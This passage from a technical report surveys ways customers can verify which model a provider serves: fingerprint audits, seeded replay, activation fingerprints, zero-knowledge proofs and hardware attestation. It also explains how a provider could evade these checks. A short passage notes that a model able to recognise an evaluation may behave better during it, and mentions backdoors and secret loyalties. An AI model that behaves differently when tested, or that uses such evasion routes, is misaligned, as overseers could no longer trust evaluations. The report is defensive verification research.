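None of these counts measures the rate of fraud. Bruckner describes his ten pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do, but his threshold shows only that they differ more than the closest 5 per cent of different-model pairs. Wu and colleagues work at Tencent, which competes with several of the clouds they tested. DeepSeek's own service passed their test, but it was also the reference, so this doesn't show that an honest host with different software would pass. In four of Zhang and colleagues' 11 mismatches, the best match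 was a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which is hard to explain as cost-cutting.

The audits show that undisclosed differences are common, and that the clearest signs of outright replacement come from unofficial resellers. They also show that a service can pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three shadow APIs, even though LLMmap identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

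### Replaying an answer with a shared seed

Comparing collections of answers wastes information. If the customer could rerun a single request and get exactly the same answer, one mismatch would expose the provider. Random token choice and rounding prevent this. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, in standard arithmetic on most machines, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order in which an accelerator adds numbers depends on its design and on how many other requests it is handling at the time. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer then differs too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one request, run 1,000 times on a large Qwen model with random choice switched off, produced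 80 different answers.

DiFR removes the first obstacle, random sampling, and tolerates the second, rounding differences. The customer and the provider agree on a seed, a number that makes a random-number generator produce the same sequence every time. In the most common method of sampling, the software takes the model's score for each candidate token, adds a random amount, and picks the token with the highest total. Suppose the genuine model scores "Paris" at 3.0 and "France" at 2.5, and the random amounts generated from the seed are 0.2 and 0.9. The totals are 3.2 and 3.4, so the next token should be "France". If rounding moves the scores by only a hundredth, an honest provider will still choose "France". If the provider returns "Paris", the gap of 0.2 is too large for rounding to explain.

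The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished answer through the genuine model in one pass, which is three to five times faster than generating the answer, and averages these gaps over many tokens. Honest providers match the verifier on more than 98 per cent of tokens. Karvonen and colleagues could tell a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly after 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory at 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. A verifier without a shared seed can measure how likely the provider's words are, on average, under the genuine model. A provider can restore that average by adjusting the randomness of a compressed model, but the shared seed blocks this trick.

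Someone still has to decide whether differences caused by rounding are harmless. On the same Qwen model, one widely used serving program differed from another by about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Deciding whether a difference of that size is harmless amounts to choosing the allowance ε in Zhou and colleagues' definition of what the customer is paying for.

All this requires the provider to accept seeds from customers and disclose how it samples. vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, already supports both. Without that cooperation, a customer can set the temperature (the amount of randomness) to zero, which should make the model always choose its top-scoring token. This test works today with any provider of an open-weight model and would catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could evade it by running the genuine model for zero-temperature requests and a cheaper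 one for the rest.

### Activation fingerprints and refereed delegation

A verifier needs far fewer tokens if the provider also sends some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes to produce each token. In TOPLOC, a scheme from 2025, the provider records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the model's last hidden layer and sends them in compressed form with the answer. The verifier runs the answer through the published weights and checks that the same activations appear. Zhou and colleagues say TOPLOC can detect changes of model, prompt and precision. Karvonen and colleagues report that its fixed threshold misses slight changes such as compression, and propose a variant that compares random mixtures of the activations. The variant detects a 4-bit copy of the model from two tokens and sends 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC.

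These schemes need no shared seed, but the provider has to modify its serving software and send extra data with its answers. The verifier still needs the weights and enough chips to run them. The fingerprint shows that the genuine model would produce these activations when given this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could let a small model write the answer and then run the genuine model over it once to produce a valid fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues reply that such a provider would incur the costs it hoped to avoid. By their own figures, though, running the model once over finished text is several times faster than generating the text with it, so the provider might still save some money.

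Refereed delegation lets a customer check a result without running the model. The customer gives the same job to two or more providers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, a referee finds out who is wrong without repeating the whole job. Each provider has committed to its intermediate results, so the referee compares them at the halfway point, then at the quarter or three-quarter point, and keeps halving the range that contains the first disagreement. Twenty comparisons are enough to find it among a million steps. The referee then recomputes that one step and rejects the provider that got it wrong. The customer gets the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest.

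Differences in rounding would make this procedure unworkable, because two honest providers with different chips would constantly disagree. Verde, a system that the company Gensyn published in 2025, adapts refereed delegation to AI with a software library that fixes the order of every addition, so that different chips give identical results. Providers have to adopt that library, and the customer pays for every job at least twice. The method also requires two providers that have the same weights and do not collude. This is easy to arrange when the weights are published, but the developer of a closed-weight model would have to share its weights with a second provider.

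### When the provider recognises a test

A tester can easily detect even a small amount of cheating if the provider treats every request alike. Suppose the provider diverts a share q of requests to a cheaper model, and the tester recognises each diverted answer with probability d. Each query then exposes the provider with probability qd, and n independent queries expose it with probability 1 − (1 − qd)^n. If q is 5 per cent, d is 0.5 and n is 100, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92 per cent. The formula assumes that the tester never wrongly flags an answer from the published model. If 1 per cent of those answers were flagged, an honest provider would fail a test of 100 queries 63 per cent of the time, so in practice testers pool the evidence from many answers before judging the provider.

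If the provider recognises every test query and answers it from the genuine model, q and the chance of detection are both zero, however many queries the tester sends. A provider that recognises nine tests in ten still reduces the chance of detection in this example from 92 to 22 per cent. Wu and colleagues point out that any fixed list of questions has this weakness once the provider knows the list. They add that keeping the list secret only delays the problem, because lists leak and providers can learn to recognise repeated questions.

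Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, argue that no software test is reliable against a determined provider. Such a provider can recognise benchmark questions and can instruct a model to give a false name when asked what it is. The classifiers they trained to tell 8-bit copies from the originals did no better than chance. The discrepancy test also fell to chance level when 20 per cent of the answers came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the genuine model. Tests can also cast suspicion on honest providers. Across 100 requests with random choice switched off, no answer from a commercial API exactly matched that of the researchers' own copy. Token probabilities provide much stronger evidence, but providers can withhold them. Cai and colleagues instead favour trusted execution environments, in which the chip reports what it is running.

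The mixing experiment involves a change that is hard to detect, but compressing a model to 8 bits for one request in five saves the provider little and usually does the customer little harm. Switching to another company's model is far easier to detect. Tests are also harder to recognise when their prompts resemble ordinary traffic. Zhu and colleagues designed their prompts to do this, and Bruckner notes that people can word a request for a random colour in endless ways. But neither has shown that this defence works. Zhu and colleagues did not try their test against a provider that knows the method, and Bruckner left the experiment with reworded questions for later.

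The most convincing reply is for customers to stop sending tests and instead record their ordinary requests and answers, then later replay a random sample. The provider cannot tell which requests will be checked, because it must choose a model for each one before the sample is picked. DiFR makes this practical at normal settings, but only if the provider accepts seeds. The provider could still treat known auditors honestly and cheat other customers. Cai and colleagues therefore seem right about outsiders acting alone, but too pessimistic about providers that agree to let customers replay their answers.

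### Models whose weights are secret

An outsider cannot use replay or activation fingerprints when the weights are secret, but they can still help the developer. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed a bug in its service that had gone unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A developer that routinely replayed its traffic might catch such a fault sooner.

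An outsider can compare a reseller with the developer's own API, as Zhang's team and Bruckner did. Zhou and colleagues note that a customer checking the developer itself can only compare the API's current outputs with its past ones. Gao and colleagues' test works for this if last month's answers replace the reference set. Wu and colleagues describe cheaper methods, including one that tracks the probability of a single output token.

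Comparing a served model's answers from month to month can reveal that something changed, but not whether the change was an improvement, a repair or a downgrade. It also cannot show that the first answers came from the model the developer advertised, or that customers were billed correctly. If a developer had used a compressed model to answer a tenth of requests since launch, every month's answers would contain the same mixture and the comparison would find no change.

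## Proving which secret model produced an answer

A developer that keeps its weights secret can still prove which model answered a request. It publishes a commitment to the weights once, then attaches to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that those weights produce that answer from that request. Customers can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider or its chip maker. Using hardware that reports what it is running takes much less computation, but customers then have to trust the chip maker.

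### How a proof of inference works

The provider needs an exact description of the model as a long list of additions, multiplications and table lookups on whole numbers, including every rounding step. The procedure is then as follows:

1. The provider arranges the weights in a hash tree, like the one that exchanges use for customers' balances, and publishes the root as its commitment.
2. The customer sends a request with a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old answer and its proof.
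3. The provider runs the model and records the trace, which consists of all the intermediate results.
4. The provider commits to the trace and proves that it starts from the request, ends in the answer, and follows the list of operations with the committed weights.
5. The customer checks the proof against the published commitment, the request and the answer.

Checking a result can take far less computation than running the model, because a random test can expose an error without repeating the work. Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, mention one such test, which Freivalds published in 1977, for products of matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose the weights W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the inputs X have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and the provider claims that their product Y has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The checker picks a random pair, say (1, 3). Multiplying Y by this pair gives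 85 and 193. Multiplying X by the pair gives 23 and 31, and multiplying W by those two numbers also gives 85 and 193, so the claim passes. If the provider had written 51 instead of 50, multiplying Y by the pair would have given 196 instead of 193, and the results would not have matched. For matrices with n rows and n columns, the test takes about 3n² multiplications, while the full product takes n³.

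Freivalds' test requires the verifier to have the weights. Proof systems avoid this by encoding the tables of numbers as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if two polynomials agree at a point picked at random from 2^128 possibilities, they are almost certainly the same. The provider opens its commitments only at such random points and adds random masks to hide the values. For operations such as exponentials, the provider proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table.

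The random points usually come from hashing everything the provider has committed to so far, a method called the Fiat–Shamir transform. This lets anyone check the proof without having taken part in producing it. But a cheating provider can change a random value in its commitment to get new points and try again, so the chance of success on each attempt must be small enough that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail.

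Cryptographers ask three things of such a system:

- *Soundness* means that a provider cannot get a false statement accepted, except with a tiny, stated probability.
- *Completeness* means that an honest provider can always produce a proof that passes. This has nothing to do with the completeness of a provider's disclosures.
- *Zero knowledge* means that the proof reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. The formal test is whether somebody without the weights could write a program that produces imitation proofs, using control over the random points that a real prover lacks, which nobody can tell from real ones. If so, the real proofs cannot contain information about the weights.

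The third property is essential for a secret model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a fast system without it and calculates how soon the weights would leak. The system stores the weights in columns with enough redundancy to reconstruct a whole column from half of its entries. Each proof reveals 153 random groups of entries out of 2^22 (about 4.2 million). After T proofs, someone who collects them can expect to hold a fraction 1 − e^(−153T/2^22) of each column, which reaches one half at about 19,000 proofs. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

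### The integer copy and the model that customers use

Companies serve their models in floating-point arithmetic, which causes the rounding differences that replay methods have to tolerate. A proof needs an exact statement, so most systems instead prove the computation of a copy of the model converted to integer arithmetic.

Solberg's integer copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, differs slightly from the original. It scored 81.8 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, against 83.2 per cent for the original. But on Wikipedia text, the two ranked the same next token first at only 86.3 per cent of positions. If matches were independent, they would agree on all of a 20-token answer about one time in twenty. A provider that serves the original therefore cannot use the copy to prove most of its answers, and would have to serve the copy itself. Solberg's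 software for doing this runs about as fast as a common 8-bit version of the model for a single user, and at 79 per cent of that version's speed when generating text for 32 requests at once.

A proof can correctly show that a copy of a model produced an answer even when the copy is useless. Lim and Yong's first integer copy of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, wrote nonsense because it kept too few bits for the values passed between layers. After a repair, its preferred token matched the floating-point model's at about 85 per cent of positions.

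*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) removes the need for an integer copy of the model. The provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and records the inputs and outputs of each large operation. It then proves that each output it has to check differs from the exact result for the recorded inputs by no more than rounding could cause. Errors do not build up from layer to layer, because every check starts from recorded values.

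This works only if the provider's software stays within the agreed margin. In tests on five models, none of about 1.85 million honest blocks of computation fell outside it. But when Song tested a small model with the default settings of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, 2,268 of 3,024 rows fell outside the margin, by up to 31 times the permitted error. Correcting the setting and computing the model's final scores more precisely reduced serving speed by 1.2 to 2.7 per cent.

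Failures of honest proofs would annoy customers, and each one would also leak a little about the hidden values inside the model, because whether a proof fails depends on those values. Song calculates that a failure rate of one in a million would give an attacker a real advantage after about a million requests.

### Full proofs and their cost

Complete proofs take much less computation than they did in 2024, when Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM. Solberg reports that zkLLM took 803 seconds on one A100 chip to prove a 13-billion-parameter model's pass over 2,048 tokens.

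Anthropic's FlashProve, from 2026, can handle a version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. On one H100, a newer chip, it proves 24 passages of 1,024 tokens in 223 seconds and keeps the weights hidden. Per token and active parameter, that is about 54 times faster than zkLLM. Song reports that proving still takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary deployment takes for prefill, the stage in which the model reads the prompt.

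By default, each FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the passage. The proofs do not cover random sampling, which most chat services use to choose words, and a provider can cut a reply short and pass it off as complete. Solberg's Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the rule for when to stop. It proves 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. Depending on the length and number of texts, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, even without zero knowledge.

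### Proving a random sample of the computation

A provider can reduce the computation needed for a proof by committing to the whole trace and then proving only randomly chosen parts. Lim and Yong did this in September 2026 with Llama-2-70B, which they divided into 163 chunks. The provider proves the two chunks that contain the request and the answer, plus three chosen at random from the other 161. Producing the proof took 1,259 seconds and checking it took 46 seconds. The run was limited to eight tokens of text, and the integer inference before the proof took more than 13 hours. The prototype does not hide the weights.

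If only one of the 161 chunks is wrong, the chance of catching it is 3/161, or 1.9 per cent. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would take 160 independent audits of the same cheat. The provider also must not choose the sample. When Lim and Yong let a cheating provider on a small model retry until the sample missed the false chunks, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. In the 70B setting, a provider with one bad chunk would need an average of 1.02 attempts to avoid detection. Lim and Yong therefore recommend that an outsider supply the random choice after the provider has committed to the trace.

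Song's system makes far more checks. Suppose a fraction f of the computation is bad, and the provider must prove that k randomly chosen pieces are correct. The chance that every check misses the bad part is (1 − f)^k. If half the computation is bad, 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^−105. A provider that makes 2^64 attempts then escapes detection with probability at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, or about one in two trillion. If only a tenth is bad, the same bound takes 691 checks.

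These numbers apply separately to three pools: the computation on the input, the computation behind the generated text, and the choice of each token. With a single pool, a provider could generate the answer to a very long prompt with a cheap model and stay under the threshold, because that step might be only 5 per cent of the total computation. Together, the three pools require 315 checks for a threshold of one half and 2,073 for a threshold of one tenth. Song estimates that the stricter threshold takes 6.6 times as much work.

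Song sets the default threshold at one half and warns that a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. The guarantee does not cover cheating below the threshold, but the formula suggests that the real limit is lower, because a single bad piece in the sample makes the proof fail. A provider whose computation in one pool is 1 per cent bad passes on the first attempt 35 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent it needs about 64,000 attempts, which would take 13 minutes at the speed Lim and Yong measured. At one third it needs about 2^61 attempts, still within the 2^64 Song allows for. Small-scale cheating therefore passes, either by luck or through retries, although it saves the provider less. If an outsider supplies the random seed after the provider has committed, the provider cannot retry. A faster setting of Song's system works this way, with 51 checks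 per pool.

Counting bad pieces can understate cheating. In one test, a cheating provider skipped every other layer and recorded zeros, which saved 38 per cent of the computation. Because anything multiplied by zero is correctly zero, only about 0.01 per cent of the computation counted as bad. Song now counts a piece as bad if any of the recent steps it depends on is bad. The paper gives two figures for the bad share under this rule, 38 and 98.7 per cent. The lower figure is below the default threshold, but 105 checks would still almost certainly catch the cheat.

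Song also lists what the system does not cover:

- A provider that has done all the computation can still alter a small share of the tokens or nudge the random choice between them.
- The model may cut its own reasoning short.
- Outside tools that the model uses may return false information.
- A provider can construct a fake trace that is consistent wherever the checks look. One such trick could save about 70 per cent of the work of processing a prompt while only about 4 per cent counts as bad.
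- A provider can ignore the parts of a long text that matter least to the next word, if the effect is smaller than rounding. With perfect knowledge of which parts to drop, it could save up to 55 per cent of the computation at 32,768 tokens, or 37 per cent if it also has to record one more number for each step.
- The first version does not cover token probabilities, sampling settings that the user chooses, or text written by other models, such as summaries of hidden reasoning.
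- The committed model may contain a backdoor.

Song regards the fake traces as too exotic to matter, since their only use is to defeat the checks. That is reasonable if a provider just wants to save money when its service is busy, but a provider set on deceiving its customers would have good reason to create them.

### The distance from a large service's traffic

| System | Model | What the provider proves | Proving time | Weights hidden? |
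|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 803 s | Yes |
| FlashProve | 400 billion, about 16 billion active | 24 passages of 1,024 tokens, with one token checked in each | 223 s | Yes |
| Lim and Yong | 70 billion | 5 of 163 chunks, with room for 8 tokens | 1,259 s | No |
| Solberg | 32 billion | A whole reply, 4,096 tokens with the prompt | 92.5 s | No |
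| Song | 0.6 billion | 153 random checks on one reply | 450 s | Intended, but the security proof is unfinished |

The times are not directly comparable, because the chips and the statements being proved differ. Song's 450 seconds are for the faster setting, in which a cheat has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Checking the proof took 10.8 seconds on a CPU. The 10 milliseconds given in the paper's abstract applies to a test circuit of only 64 rows. Including preparation, the provider's work took about 103 times as long as generating the reply. The stricter setting, with 315 checks, took 3,878 seconds on a smaller chip for an exchange of 152 tokens.

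FlashProve shows that a model's size no longer rules out a proof, but the volume of traffic is still a problem. At its rate of about 111 tokens per second, a service that handled a trillion tokens a day (a round number for illustration) would need around 104,000 H100 chips just for the proofs. Each proof would check one token after a passage of 1,024. Customers often send documents many times longer, and the computation needed for attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones, grows with the square of the length.

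Song therefore suggests proving about 1 per cent of replies, which would roughly double the total computation if a proof takes 100 times as much as inference. The provider commits to the trace of each reply when the reply is finished, and only afterwards learns which ones it has to prove. So, as when customers replay a random sample of their recorded requests, it cannot recognise an audit in time to behave well. If it used a cheaper model for 5 per cent of replies, 100 random audits would have a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The provider must keep its traces until the audit, and customers have to treat a refusal to prove a selected reply as a failed audit, because otherwise the provider could refuse whenever a bad reply was selected.

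On these figures, auditing a small share of answers looks affordable for customers who value it highly, such as a hospital or a court, but proving every answer from a large commercial service looks too expensive.

### A valid proof about the wrong model

Even a perfect proof can't show that the committed model is the one the customer wanted. Suppose a company trains a strong model and a small one, advertises the strong model's test scores, but publishes a commitment to the small model's weights. Every customer then gets the small model, and every answer can carry a valid proof. As Lim and Yong write, a commitment binds particular weights, "not a marketing name". Proofs can expose a provider that switches to a weaker model after publishing its commitment, but not one that served the weaker model from the start.

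The committed model could also be unsafe or have the kind of secret loyalty Forethought describes. Even a commitment to a large model doesn't show that the provider did the computation a large model normally requires. Song cites Hollow-LLM, an attack published by Gong, Liu and Li in 2026, in which a provider fills much of a nominally large network with zeros or simple patterns. The network then takes little computation to run, even though its public dimensions are large.

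Independent evaluations can close part of this gap if they use the same commitment. Suppose an evaluator sends exam questions to the service, demands a proof with each answer, and publishes a signed statement that the model with commitment c scored 84 per cent. A customer whose answers come with proofs against c then knows she is using the model that earned that score. The provider cannot show the evaluator a strong model and sell customers a weak one under the same commitment. If it committed to the small model at launch, the evaluation would reveal that model's poor performance.

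Expensive proofs are also practical for evaluation, because a test has a fixed number of questions. At Solberg's price of 6.4 cents for a proof of 4,096 tokens, proving the answers to all 14,042 MMLU questions would cost about $900. A secret model would need a zero-knowledge system, and a larger model would cost more to prove, but even a hundred times that sum would be small compared with the cost of training.

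The commitment has to include more than the weights, because a provider could allow more reasoning on the evaluator's requests than on everyone else's, or add different hidden instructions. Song's commitment includes the hidden prompts and the rules for choosing tokens, and the provider proves that it rendered the reasoning settings as agreed. Solberg's system instead requires the customer to see the whole text the model receives, so the check fails if there is a hidden prompt.

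A test score is still evidence only about what the evaluator tested. The developer may have trained the model on the test questions, and a model that can recognise an evaluation may behave better during it than in ordinary use, even though its weights are the same. Tying a safety evaluation to a commitment is valuable because it rules out a swap between the test and the sale, but it does not fix a weak evaluation. A high score also does not show that the model is the provider's best.

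### Cryptographic assumptions after the AI results of 2026

All these proofs depend on assumptions that cryptographers have tested but not proved. Both zkLLM and Lim and Yong's prototype use commitments based on elliptic curves. Lim and Yong's version also needs secret setup values that somebody must destroy, since anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Their prototype used test values, which were adequate for measuring speed but not for security.

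FlashProve, Sable and FlashProve-Next rely on hash functions and error-correcting codes instead. Song assumes that the hash function that picks the random checks behaves like a truly random function. Inside the proof, the system uses a second hash function, Poseidon2, whose computations take less work to prove. Song must also assume that a provider can obtain Poseidon2's outputs only by computing them. Secrecy also depends on the AES cipher, which generates some of the random masks. Song used the proof checker Lean to verify much of the mathematics, but not the link from the abstract protocol to the program that builds the proofs. For the faster version, parts of the arguments for both soundness and secrecy are unfinished.

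The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December matter most for the systems that use elliptic curves. If Valsorda's inference about 256-bit curves is right, commitments based on similar mathematics may be unsafe too. But zkLLM and the prototype by Lim and Yong use different curves from the common signature schemes, and without details of the attack, outsiders cannot tell whether it works on those curves. If it does, a provider could commit to one model and later open the commitment as if it had contained another. No public result so far undermines the hash-based systems, but providers may still sign their commitments with a vulnerable scheme, which would let a forger publish a false commitment in a provider's name.

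Another result from 2026, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is less alarming for cryptography than it sounds. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. It held that any method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with n. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted it with a faster algorithm, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow described that month, and Anthropic published its own refutation. Whether P equals NP, which matters more for cryptography, remains open.

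An algorithm that is faster for very large n may not be useful against a particular hash function. An attacker could write the task of finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash as a 3-SAT problem with, say, 20,000 variables. If the algorithm took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps (a formula chosen only for illustration), it would need about 2^1,400 steps, while guessing inputs directly takes about 2^256. The refutation also does not change the sampling figure of 2^−105, which follows from probability alone, provided the hash function picks the checks unpredictably.

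The results of 2026 do weaken the usual reason for trusting a cryptographic function, which is that experts have attacked it for years and failed. AI systems have now found in days what people had missed for decades. That should worry users of Poseidon2 more than users of SHA-256, because Poseidon2 is newer and fewer people have tried to break it.

If the proof system is later broken, a customer who checked a proof before anyone could forge one still has good evidence, as long as she can show when she received it. But someone who saved old proofs could then extract information about the weights from them.

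The adversary in this guarantee is the provider, which is also unusually well placed to find a way to break the proofs. Two providers found the weaknesses announced in December. A provider that kept such a discovery secret could forge proofs that everyone else would accept, and outsiders would be less likely to find the same flaw the further its private models were ahead. Customers could demand proofs from two systems that rest on different assumptions, so that the provider would have to break both, but producing the proofs would cost roughly twice as much.

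## Hardware that reports what software it is running

Generating a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than generating the answer it verifies. Attestation, in which a chip signs a report of the software it has loaded, slows a model far less. The chip runs the software inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of the processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner. As long as the chip works as its maker promises, a provider that owns the server cannot read what the program is processing or forge the report.

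### Attestation step by step

Early TEEs had little memory and ran only software written specially for them. As MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains, newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how such a machine proves to a customer what it is running. Suppose the customer is a hospital that wants a model to read patient notes:

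1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can recognise a genuine chip's signature.
2. When the provider starts the protected machine, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything the machine holds in memory.
3. The software loads in layers, from the firmware (the low-level code that starts the hardware) up to the program that runs the model. Each layer hashes the next before passing control to it. These hashes are the measurement, and changing one byte of any layer changes it.
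4. The machine generates a fresh pair of keys for encrypted communication. The hospital sends a random number, and the chip signs a report that contains this number, the measurement and the new public key.
5. The hospital's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks that the random number is its own, and compares the measurement with the value it expects. Only if everything matches does it encrypt the notes with the public key in the report and send them.

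The random number stops the provider from reusing an old report. The public key stops the provider from passing the check with a genuine machine and then sending the notes to another, because only the measured software holds the private key that can decrypt them.

A valid report gives little assurance if the software it describes is badly designed. For example, if the protected machine accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the program after the chip has signed the report. Engineers therefore remove remote logins and restrict what the program can send out.

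### Identifying the model as well as the program

The measurement may cover the program that runs the model but not the model itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) recommends a design in which the protected program is a general-purpose loader that decrypts weights and runs them. One inspected loader can then serve many models, but a customer cannot tell from its measurement which model is answering.

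To prove which model is running, the loader must also hash the weights and either put the hash in the signed report or reject any weights not on a list that was measured along with the loader. The customer compares the hash with the developer's published commitment, so the weights can stay secret. Cai and colleagues note that this approach requires open-source serving software and some way for customers to obtain and verify the hashes.

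The measurement should also cover the system prompt, which contains the model's hidden instructions. Microsoft's Azure confidential inference service does this, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026). Microsoft publishes a policy, which anyone can verify, listing the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt. A customer who requires a hardware report of the measurement before every session has evidence about all the answers in that session, whereas replay and sampled proofs check only some answers.

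### Signed receipts

A provider could also just sign its answers. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a format in which the provider signs a hash of the customer's request together with a hash of the response. If the answer arrives in pieces, the provider hashes each piece together with the running hash of all earlier ones, so a gateway between provider and customer cannot drop, reorder or cut off pieces unnoticed. A gateway that legitimately changes a request, for example by adding a safety instruction, can sign a receipt for the change.

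The provider controls the signing key, so the receipt is only the provider's own statement. Guan states that the receipt does not prove which weights or hardware produced the answer, or that the signer is honest. A provider could serve a weaker model than it claims and still issue a valid receipt for every answer.

Receipts are still useful against resellers. If OpenAI issued them, a shadow API that sold a small open-weight model as GPT-5 could not produce OpenAI's signature. Receipts also let a customer show a court what she asked and what the provider answered.

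### Reproducible builds and transparency logs

A measurement shows that a machine is running a particular piece of software, but a customer also needs to know what that software does. Publishing the source code lets outsiders read it, but they still have to check that the measured file was compiled from it. Compiling the same code twice can produce different files, for instance if the compiler inserts the date. A reproducible build removes such differences, so everyone who compiles the published source gets the same file and the same measurement.

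Few hospitals would rebuild the program themselves, but they don't have to. All honest rebuilders get the same result, so Trask and colleagues point out that just one of them can expose a substitution by publishing a mismatch. Without reproducible builds, whoever compiles the program could add a function that leaks data, and nobody would find it by reading the source.

Some of the lowest layers remain closed because AMD and Intel supply firmware that outsiders cannot rebuild. Trask and colleagues think this adds little risk, because customers already rely on the same company's signing keys and every user of a chip gets the same firmware. The operator of one service therefore cannot give a targeted user a special version.

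The operator could, however, prepare a special version of the software above the firmware and get one customer's device to accept it. A transparency log makes this difficult to hide. It is a public list of measurements that the operator can add to, but nobody can remove an entry without detection. If devices accept only measurements on the list, every version that receives data leaves a public record. The operator must also show everyone the same list, a requirement that Peter Todd raised about proofs of reserves. A log does not stop the operator from adding a harmful version, so outsiders have to read what the log contains.

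### Private-inference services

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the most complete public design, a service introduced in 2024 for requests that need a larger model than an iPhone can run. The servers use Apple's own chips and have no remote login and no general-purpose logging. The phone encrypts each request for particular servers, and does so only after their attested measurements match an entry in a public log. Apple also publishes each version of the software for inspection, but it may wait up to 90 days after logging the version, or until a relevant update comes out if that is sooner. A harmful version could therefore run for weeks before outsiders could examine it.

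Apple also hides which user sent a request. A relay run by another company conceals the phone's internet address, and a single-use credential shows that the request is authorised without identifying the user. This is meant to stop an attacker from steering one person's requests to a compromised server. As a side effect, it makes the service nearly non-discriminatory, because the servers that run the model cannot pick out a user to refuse or serve badly. However, whoever issues the credentials could still refuse a particular phone.

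None of Apple's five requirements for the system covers which model answers a request. The servers protect the model files from tampering, but Apple chooses the model. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review, adds that attestation gives users only limited guarantees here because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

In 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, which use Nvidia accelerators, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, any component that could leak user data needs attestation from at least two independent vendors, and an append-only ledger lists every machine in the fleet. Apple alone still approves the software. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

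Google's own service gives outsiders less to check. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which Google's servers attest to one another, and Google checks the reports against internal reference values. The company publishes a ledger of the programs' hashes, but in November 2025 it was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence. A phone connects to any server that can use a certain key, so the user has to trust Google to give that key only to servers that have passed its checks.

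Google hired the security firm NCC Group, which spent 100 person-days auditing the design. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found strong protection against rogue employees but concluded that Google as an organisation could still choose to expose user data, for example by authorising a modified server that sends copies elsewhere. They knew of no commercially reasonable way to prevent this.

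Other companies build on confidential computing for Nvidia's accelerators, which extends the trusted execution environment (TEE) from the main processor to the chip that does most of a model's arithmetic. The AI developer Cohere sells such a service with open-source, reproducible software, though some of the hardware vendor's firmware remains closed. Cohere's *Security Model* lists Cohere first among the parties that a customer does not have to trust.

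Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes work, then still at the research stage, to protect model weights from theft and prove that user data stays private. The weights remain encrypted until they reach a small trusted loader. Another server decrypts each request, prepares it for the model and encrypts it again before passing it to the loader. A key server releases decryption keys only to a loader whose attestation it has checked. Not all accelerators support confidential computing, so Anthropic would rely on its cloud suppliers for part of the protection. It is also exploring key servers run by other parties, which would let someone other than Anthropic decide whether the software gets the keys.

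| System | Protects the user's data? | Proves the model's identity to customers? | Who checks the attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Yes | Not a stated aim | The user's device, against a public log |
| Google Private AI Compute | Yes, mainly against insiders | Not a stated aim | Google's internal systems |
| Azure confidential inferencing | Yes | Yes, for versions named in the published policy | Anyone who uses the policy |
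| Anthropic's research design | Yes | Not a stated aim | A key server |

Most of these projects therefore address privacy. In the three that do not aim to verify the model's identity, a provider could run a weaker model than its customers expect. Adding that verification would require a published commitment to the weights and a loader that checks the weights against it, but no new hardware.

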